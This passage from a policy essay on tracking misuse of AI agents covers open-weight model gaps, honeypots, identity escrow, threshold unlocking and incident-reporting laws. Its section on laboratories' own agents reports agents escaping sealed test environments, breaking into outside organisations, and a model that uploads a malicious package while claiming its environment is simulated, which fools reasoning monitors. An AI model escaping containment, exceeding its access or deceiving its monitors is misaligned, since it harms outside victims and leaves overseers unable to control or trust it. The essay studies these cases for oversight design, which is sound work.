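Self-hosting would matter less if downloadable models were much weaker. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. Two other groups have made similar comparisons for hacking ability: the research organisation Epoch AI, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the UK's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

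| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Distance behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the leading American one | General | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions, possibly because developers prepare their models for the public ones.

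Open-weight models can already do serious harm. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 each. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI.

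Provider statistics still have some value as an early warning because of this gap. If a new kind of attack requires the best public model, it will first appear among providers' customers. On these measures, a government would have roughly three to seven months before attackers could carry out the same attack with a downloaded model on rented servers. Attackers using consumer hardware might have to wait longer, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on it took up to a year to catch up.

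Officials could use that time to fix the weaknesses the attack exploits. They have no such time to prepare for attacks that open-weight models can already carry out. Uren (2026) interprets a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries, as recognition that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users.

### When misuse moves instead of falling

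The runs missing from providers' reports are not a random sample, because people with the most to hide have the most reason to leave a provider that reads their runs. Chan and colleagues warn that a malicious user could run an agent privately to avoid detection.

Suppose 1,000 people each make ten dangerous runs a day, all through providers that report. Over a year, the number of such people grows to 1,500, but 900 of them move to self-hosted models. Only 5% of all other activity moves:

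| | Start of the year | End of the year |
|---|---|---|
| People who misuse agents | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Those still using a reporting provider | 1,000 | 600 |
| Actual dangerous runs per day | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Reported dangerous runs per day | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| All runs at reporting providers per day | 100 million | About 95 million |

Reported misuse falls by 40% while actual misuse rises by 50%. A government that knows that about 5% of activity has left will still underestimate the problem if it assumes the missing runs resemble the rest. Dividing 6,000 by 0.95 gives an estimate of about 6,300 dangerous runs, less than half the true number.

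If misuse grows by a fraction *g* and a fraction *m* of it moves out of sight, the reported figure falls whenever

(1 + *g*)(1 − *m*) < 1.

If misuse grew by 50% but more than a third of it moved to agents that no provider reports on, the reports would show a decline. Perfect classifiers, exact counts and secure aggregation would not prevent this error.

When a provider closes accounts for misuse, some people may give up and others may start running a model on their own hardware. Both would lower the amount of misuse the provider measures, and it can't tell which happened. It should therefore report a fall in misuse on its service, not a fall in misuse overall.

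One argument for aggregate telemetry over traceable identity is that it gives attackers little reason to leave providers that report on agents, because nobody can link a count to an account. An identifier that leads to an attacker's name gives them a strong reason to leave. The advantage is smaller in practice, because providers already block dangerous requests and suspend accounts for their own reasons.

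### Laboratories' own agents

OpenAI was testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of the activity came from an internal model the company had not intended to release. The agents were supposed to solve hacking exercises inside sealed environments. They found a way out through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and looked for the answers elsewhere.

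OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. On July 5, after the agents' activity caused an outage, investigators found that someone had gained administrator access to Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on July 7.

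The main break-in at Hugging Face took place from July 11 to 13. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer, to find out whether the incident had affected its data.

The two companies made the connection on July 20 by comparing evidence. OpenAI had found stolen Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had left on another service, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

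Statistics on customers' usage would have left these agents out. Including internal tests would not have been enough by itself, because OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally check for dangerous hacking. It did this to measure what the models could do without them. When OpenAI later applied its automatic review system for customer products to some of the runs, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions.

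The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 runs. By the next day, staff had found six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

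That search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million internal transcripts. Its software selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in every 69 million of the transcripts. A random audit of 250,000 transcripts would have had a 0.4% chance of including any of them. The targeted search worked because Anthropic knew what to look for and still had the records.

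Privacy International's *When AI agents act outside their remit* cites similar incidents at Meta and Amazon. In the UK AI Security Institute's own testing, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model was deliberately given internet access and was running without its usual hacking safeguards. Government testers therefore need to report on their own agents too.

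### What a laboratory could count

Counting attempted attacks would reveal little about a laboratory's hacking tests, because agents in those tests are supposed to attempt attacks. A laboratory could instead count connections to the public internet from environments that should have none. The normal count would be zero, so a single connection would stand out.

Even a good alert is of little use if nobody understands what it means. OpenAI's staff investigated the June 27 alert and traced it to the message board, but they let the test continue. Rules requiring them to pause the test and tell another team might have helped more than a more sensitive detector.

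Automated monitors can also miss harmful actions because they accept an agent's own explanation. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated. Anthropic later tested monitors that read models' reasoning. These monitors caught the other incidents but missed this one because they accepted the model's claim. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

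User privacy is a much smaller obstacle in laboratories, because the prompts come from the company's tests instead of its customers. An outside investigator can therefore read complete transcripts instead of relying on public statistics with noise added. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. Companies that want to protect trade secrets can use a confidentiality agreement.

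### What cloud companies can see

Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could look for customers who run agents on a large scale, because such deployments use noticeable amounts of hardware. The companies could then ask these customers to show that they monitor their agents. A government could receive the number of large deployments without the customers' names.

Reporting by cloud companies would cover a company with thousands of agents better than a small group of attackers. If one rented server can run 50 agents at once, a group attacking a hospital with ten agents would look to the cloud company like an ordinary customer with one server. Attackers using their own hardware wouldn't appear in the reports at all.

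The customer may also be a victim. During the Hugging Face attack, one of OpenAI's agents took over somebody else's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and used it as a base for further attacks. Modal's records would have pointed to the application's owner.

Looking inside customers' servers would reveal more, but it would greatly reduce privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that a few companies dominate cloud computing, so monitoring all their customers would amount to monitoring much of society.

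### What websites and tools can see

Websites and online services can detect an agent's requests wherever its model runs. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems before it knew whose agents were responsible, as OpenAI acknowledged. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports about 17,600 recovered agent actions over roughly four and a half days. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package that Mythos 5 had uploaded after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it.

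The two organisations that noticed nothing show how uneven this protection is. Sharing protected data would help when an agent tries many targets. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one. If the agent used only one address and 1% of those targets had shared their connection logs through a scheme like the one for Canadian research institutions, about 90 logs would have contained that address, and private matching could then have found it.

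An agent that goes straight to one company would leave its address in only one log. Services also have trouble telling agents from people, because an agent can use a website through a browser as a person would. Their counts therefore measure attacks better than they measure how many of the attackers are AI agents.

### Honeypots

A honeypot is a decoy computer system with no legitimate users. Almost any attempt to break into it is suspicious, so a honeypot avoids the problem of finding ten dangerous runs among 100 million harmless ones. It also collects very little information about honest people.

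Ordinary automated scanners attack honeypots too. To pick out AI agents, the operator can hide an instruction in the honeypot's text, such as a request to reply with a particular word. A simple scanner will ignore it, but an agent that uses a language model may follow it. The test misses agents that recognise the trick.

The chance that an agent picking targets at random reaches a decoy follows the same formula as the chance that a random audit finds a dangerous run. If one system in 1,000 is a decoy, an agent that tries 9,000 systems is almost certain to reach one, an agent that tries 100 has about a 10% chance, and an agent that tries only one has a 0.1% chance. An agent sent to attack a particular hospital has almost no chance of reaching a decoy.

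Honeypots can therefore warn of indiscriminate hacking by self-hosted agents. If AI agents start reaching honeypots twice as often while providers report no increase, some of the activity has probably moved to agents that the providers can't monitor. Honeypots would not detect an agent that helps someone make a pathogen or write fraudulent letters.

### Measuring the harm

A government can also measure harm without knowing which model, or even which kind of attacker, caused it. For example, it could track how many hospitals report break-ins, how much bank customers lose to fraud, and how soon attackers exploit a software flaw after its fix becomes public. The Firefox experiment suggests that AI will shorten the time between fix and exploit, so a sudden drop in that time would be worth investigating even if providers saw nothing unusual.

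These measures include attackers who never use a reporting provider, just as sewage tests include people who never see a doctor. In the migration example, a rise in break-ins and fraud losses would have given officials a reason to doubt the reassuring reports.

Harm figures are a useful check on trends in provider data, but they are only available after the damage is done, so they can't provide early warning of a catastrophe. They also don't show how much of the damage AI caused. Losses might rise because criminals have better agents or because more people bank online. The figures also omit attacks that victims never notice.

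### Requiring identifiers

A law requiring every agent to carry an identifier would have the same gap, because someone who runs an agent privately can leave the identifier out.

Identifiers have one advantage over statistics here, because services can refuse agents that lack them. Chan and colleagues expect that users could easily add identifiers to agents they run themselves, though an independent body might have to certify valid identifiers. A bank could then accept payments only from agents with a certified identifier, including self-hosted ones. This would give honest users a reason to identify their agents even though nobody can monitor what runs on their computers.

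Refusing access is less useful against an agent that breaks in. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face using stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws, so a rule about which agents to admit would not have stopped them. They had also escaped the environment in which OpenAI would have attached an identifier.

An attacking agent may still need ordinary services. Mythos 5 needed an email address to open its PyPI account and a phone number to get the email address. It failed to find a free phone number, then failed to obtain money to pay for one. It then found a disposable email service that did not require a phone number and that PyPI had not blocked. Identity checks would have stopped it at that point only if every suitable email service had required them, or if PyPI itself had required them.

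Requiring identifiers everywhere would also pressure people to use agents from a few approved companies, which might monitor them more than they would like. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automatic certificate for self-hosted agents, modelled on Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues security certificates to websites. They also suggest limiting the requirement to services with serious risks, such as laboratories that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals. A laboratory can refuse orders from unidentified agents wherever their models run, but it also has to stop agents from passing as human customers.

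## From an anonymous alarm to an identified agent

Suppose a government learns one morning that runs flagged for attacking hospital networks have tripled, from 400 to 1,200 a day, across all the providers that report. The providers reread some of the flagged runs and confirm that the rise is real. Someone now has to stop the agents, but the total gives them very little to work with:

| What responders need to know | What the total reveals | Who can find out |
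|---|---|---|
| Which provider's customers are involved | Nothing, if secure aggregation hides each company's count | Each provider, by comparing its own count with last week's |
| Which accounts are responsible | Nothing | The provider, if it kept a link between labels and accounts |
| Which agents are still running | Nothing, because the counts cover past runs | The provider, for agents that use its models |
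| Who controls the agents | Nothing | Whoever checked the account owner's identity, unless the account was stolen or resold |

The government can ask every provider to check its own count, and a provider that finds the rise can suspend the accounts behind it without naming anyone. Suspensions may not stop all the activity, because an agent can start other agents elsewhere. Chan and colleagues point out that no methods exist for determining when an agent has done this.

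Officials need a name to prosecute the attacker, warn someone whose account was stolen, or find the attacker's accounts with other providers. There are four main ways to get one.

### Provider logs and court orders

The simplest design leaves the records with the provider:

1. The provider stores each run with its account number for a fixed period.
2. After an alarm, its staff find the dangerous runs and suspend the accounts.
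3. Investigators ask a court for the names behind those accounts.
4. The provider hands over the records that the court order covers.

Suspending an account can take minutes, but getting the account holder's name takes as long as the court needs to rule, possibly months if the provider is abroad. The records may expire before then. In 2024, Chan and colleagues noted that Google's no-logging option kept logs for 72 hours, so a court order on the fourth day would have come too late. A government could allow officials to freeze specified records while a court decides whether to release them.

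The order also has to be narrow. If the usual 400 flags a day are all mistakes and each comes from a different account, an order covering every account flagged that day would expose 400 innocent people. An order covering only accounts that used the new attack technique would expose far fewer.

### Identity escrow

In identity escrow, a neutral party holds the link between an agent and its owner. Hadfield and colleagues propose a scheme of this kind, in which the agent carries a pseudonymous code. A website the agent visits can ignore the code, check that it is valid, or ask for particular facts, such as whether the agent has permission to transfer large sums. Investigators can obtain the owner's name only after the agent has caused harm, and only through a legal process.

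The escrow holder has a record of who owns the agent, and the website has a record of what the agent did. A thief would need both to connect an owner to an agent's actions. Two escrow holders in different countries could also each keep part of the link between agent and owner, so that neither could reveal a name alone.

Requiring harm before disclosure limits abuse, but it also keeps an attacker's name hidden while they prepare an attack. Escrow adds little privacy if the provider already knows the customer's name from a payment card. It is more useful for hiding owners from the websites their agents visit, and for self-hosted agents, which have no provider.

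### Unlocking a name after enough matches

Threshold unlocking uses cryptography to hide an account's name until a set number of its runs have been flagged. Each flagged run releases one piece of a key, and the server can't recover the key until it has enough pieces.

Suppose the threshold is two and the key is 7. The user's software picks a random line that crosses the *y*-axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The first flagged run gives the server the point (1, 10), which doesn't reveal the key because a line through that point could cross the axis anywhere. The second run gives it (2, 13). Only one line passes through both points, so the server can work out where it crosses the axis and recover the key. For a threshold of 30, the software uses a curve that takes 30 points to determine.

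Apple planned to use this technique, called secret sharing, to find known images of child sexual abuse in its iCloud Photos service. Apple (2021) describes the plan in a security review:

1. Child safety organisations supply digital fingerprints of known images. Apple keeps only those that came from at least two organisations in countries with different governments, and puts the encrypted list on every device.
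2. When someone uploads a photo, the device compares its fingerprint with the list. The device can't see the result, which it encrypts and sends with the photo in a "safety voucher".
3. Each match gives Apple's server a piece of the key. The device also sends some fake vouchers, so the server can't count the real matches before they pass the threshold.
4. Once the account passes the threshold, initially about 30 matches, the server can open the matching vouchers. These contain low-resolution copies of the images.
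5. Apple's staff look at the copies. If they confirm the match, Apple disables the account and reports it to a child safety organisation.

In Apple's CSAM detection system, photos that don't match reveal no pieces of the key (Decentralized Thoughts, *The private set intersection PSI protocol of the Apple CSAM detection system*, 2021).

Apple tested the fingerprints on 100 million innocent photos and got three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million when it set the threshold. It put the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion.

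Agent classifiers make far more mistakes. At the 0.1% false positive rate in the earlier examples, a company with 30,000 harmless runs a day would get about 30 false flags on the first day. The very accurate second reviewer would cut the rate to one in a million, and the company would then take almost three years to reach 30. However, a security researcher whose legitimate work is flagged five times a day would still reach 30 in six days.

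The threshold also protects attackers. Someone who needs only one run to cause a catastrophe would never reach it, and someone with 5,000 accounts could stay below it while making 145,000 dangerous runs, 29 on each account.

Threshold unlocking is pointless if the provider can already read the runs and see whose they are. It would be more useful with the sealed classifiers described earlier, which hide the runs and their owners from the provider. The system would have to check that the pieces of the key are genuine, because an attacker could modify their own software to send invalid ones.

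### Why Apple abandoned its plan

Critics doubted that outsiders could hold Apple to its promises. Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple's Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021) argued that the plan's privacy claims meant little without mechanisms for accountability, and proposed cryptographic ones. Under the checks in Apple's security review, users could compare the list on their device with a published fingerprint of the whole list, and auditors could confirm that Apple had added nothing to what the organisations supplied. But the auditors would not see the original images, so they could not tell whether two organisations had both submitted a picture of a protest.

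Apple dropped the plan in December 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023), partly because it could give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit. In 2023, Sarah Gardner of the child safety group Heat Initiative, who thought the plan had made Apple a leader in user privacy, asked Apple to explain the decision. AppleInsider's *Apple provides detailed reasoning behind abandoning iPhone CSAM detection* quotes the reply from Apple's director of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, who wrote that scanning for one kind of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance" and could create demand for searches of encrypted messages.

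Apple never launched the system, so nobody knows whether governments would have succeeded in expanding it. The risk would probably be greater for AI agents, because Apple's software could only recognise copies of listed images, whereas a language model can start looking for a new kind of activity as soon as someone changes its instructions.

### Identifiers that are traceable from the start

In the last design, which Estonia's planned register resembles, the link to the owner is available before anything goes wrong. A hospital that comes under attack reports the agent's identifier, and officials look up the owner without going to court. The table compares this design with the others:

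| Design | Stopping the agent | Getting a name | Who could abuse it | What it stores about innocent users | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | Minutes after the provider finds the account | As long as the court takes | Provider's staff; officials with broad court orders | Their runs and account numbers, until the records expire | Records expire; account details are false |
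| Escrow | Minutes, if the code also leads to the provider | As long as the court takes | Escrow holder; anyone who can compel it | Owners' names and codes | Agents don't register, or register under false names |
| Threshold unlocking | At once, if the sealed classifier can block a run | At once after enough matches | Whoever decides what counts as a match | Encrypted records that nobody can open below the threshold | Attackers make one run or use many accounts |
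| Traceable identifier | Minutes, if the owner or provider responds | Minutes | Anyone who can search the register | Owners' names, plus a trail of identifiers in websites' logs | Attackers remove, steal or copy identifiers |

### Incident reports

Some events are serious enough for a company to report without waiting for any statistical alarm. Laws in California and New York require this for a "critical safety incident", as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* set out. Both use the same four triggers:

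- Someone gains access to a model's trained parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
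- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

Both laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers that fail to report can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

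The European Union has two sets of rules. The European Commission's *Article 73* covers AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to companies that sign it and covers the most capable general-purpose models, which power many agents.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Developer discovers the incident |
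| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Both state laws | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to police or another suitable authority | Developer discovers the risk |
| EU code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Company learns its model was involved |
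| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU code | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | Same |
| EU Article 73 | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or critical infrastructure | Provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, learns of the incident |

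An analysis by a California State Assembly committee counts the 15 days from the incident, but the enacted law counts them from its discovery. The two dates can be months apart. Anthropic, for example, discovered in August 2026 that one of its models had broken into an outside system in January.

The Hugging Face attack shows how little these deadlines help with containment. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20, a week after the main break-in ended. If the EU code's five-day rule covered the incident and the five days ran from July 20, the report was due on July 25. The American triggers might not have applied, since no deaths or injuries were reported. The fourth trigger might have applied, but only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

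These laws also leave out most failed attempts. If a provider blocks a user who is trying to make a pathogen, nobody has been harmed and the model hasn't deceived its developer, so neither state law requires a report. The EU code mentions near misses only as background to a serious incident. Reporting catastrophic attempts one by one, as suggested in the section on statistical noise, would therefore need a new, carefully limited legal trigger.

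None of these rules requires agents to have identifiers. California's reporting form must include the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to include the user's identity. The EU code requires more detail, including the chain of events and eventually the inputs that led to the incident. Companies must keep this documentation for at least five years, while Anthropic keeps most runs on its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days by default.

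Members of the public can also report incidents in both states, so a victim doesn't have to wait for the AI company to notice. California will publish anonymous totals every year starting in 2027, and New York will do so starting in 2028. The individual reports are exempt from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) says that even the versions shared with California's legislature and governor may leave out what companies call trade secrets.

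### Whether containment can wait for a warrant

Supporters of traceable agents can argue that courts are too slow. If a judge takes two days to approve an order, an agent that attacks one hospital a minute can attack 2,880 in the meantime. Hadfield and colleagues also warn that future attackers may be much harder to trace than OpenAI was, which would leave victims with no one to hold responsible.

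The need to act quickly is a strong argument for being able to stop an agent without a warrant, but a weaker one for being able to name its owner. Hugging Face stopped the July attack on its systems before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. Even Hadfield and colleagues, who want every registered agent to be traceable, would release owners' escrowed names only through a legal process.

A label with the provider's name and a random code for each run would often be enough. A hospital could send the code to the provider, which could pause the run within minutes. Because the code changes with every run, websites couldn't use it to track innocent users. To guard against false complaints, the provider could check the run before ending it. Chan and colleagues compare such a pause to a bank temporarily suspending an account when it suspects fraud.

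This would not help with self-hosted agents or agents that have escaped their developer's controls, because neither would have to carry the label. It would also leave an attacker's accounts with other providers running. A law could let a provider share the owner's identity immediately when lives are at risk, and require a judge to review the decision the next day. This would be faster than waiting for a warrant, though the review could not undo a wrongful disclosure.

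Civil-liberties critics worry that officials will find other uses for stored identities. A register created to stop cyberattacks could later help the police find out whose agents organised a protest or searched for an abortion clinic. Apple gave a similar reason for abandoning its own plan. Courts can limit such uses, but a later government could change the law and search the names already on file.

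Others reply that escrow is still a form of identification because the agent remains traceable. That is true, but it also matters how easily officials can use the records. An official with direct access to a register could look up a million owners in an afternoon. If an escrow holder required a separate court order for each name and published the number it released, a search on that scale would be slow and visible. This protection depends on how well the courts and the escrow holder do their jobs, whereas a provider that never recorded a name can't be forced to reveal it.

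### Whether records without names stay anonymous

Removing names from runs before auditors read them might not be enough for a government to avoid the dispute, because AI agents are making it much easier to work out who a record is about. In the tiered warning system described earlier, auditors read runs with the names removed before any court identifies an account.

Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an agent that investigates people using only sources that anyone can search online. It answered intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and locations as well as professional investigators did, at one eighteenth of the cost. In a second test, volunteers rated the agent's reports about them as highly accurate, and their median estimate of how long a person would have taken to produce one was 30 hours. The agent sometimes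 found evidence of affairs, hidden relatives and home addresses. One method was to infer a person's time zone from when they saved changes to software code.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about de-identified records, because the agent looked for facts about a known person rather than using facts to identify an unknown one. But identifying someone from a record uses many of the same skills, and an agent could also test its guesses by investigating each candidate. On a budget that would pay professionals to investigate 1,000 candidates, a government could have agents investigate 18,000.

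*Profiling for Pennies* (2026) gives the example of someone who posts a conference acceptance email with the personal details covered up and mentions that it is their first paper. Another of their posts praises the food near campus and shows which city they are in. An agent can compare these clues with the conference's public list of papers, authors and universities to narrow down who they are.

A log of an agent's work may contain many more clues to its user's identity. Suppose a provider has 50 million users, and a log shows that one of them lives in a city that is home to one in 500 users, has a job that one in 200 share, and has a child with an illness that affects one in 1,000 families. If these facts are independent, the expected number of other users who fit all three is 0.5, and there is about a 60% chance that nobody else does. Removing the user's name would do little to protect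 them from someone who could look up the three facts elsewhere.

Differential privacy guards against this in published counts, but it doesn't protect the runs that auditors read. Removing names from those runs may hide attackers better than it hides innocent people, because an attacker who expects an audit can leave personal details out of their prompts, while a parent asking about a sick child has no reason to.

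Auditors should therefore treat runs without names as personal data. They could read these runs on computers with no internet connection and no way to copy the text, and a law could make it a crime to identify someone without a court's permission. The auditors' own AI tools should also have no internet access, since an agent that can search the web might identify a user while checking whether a run was dangerous.
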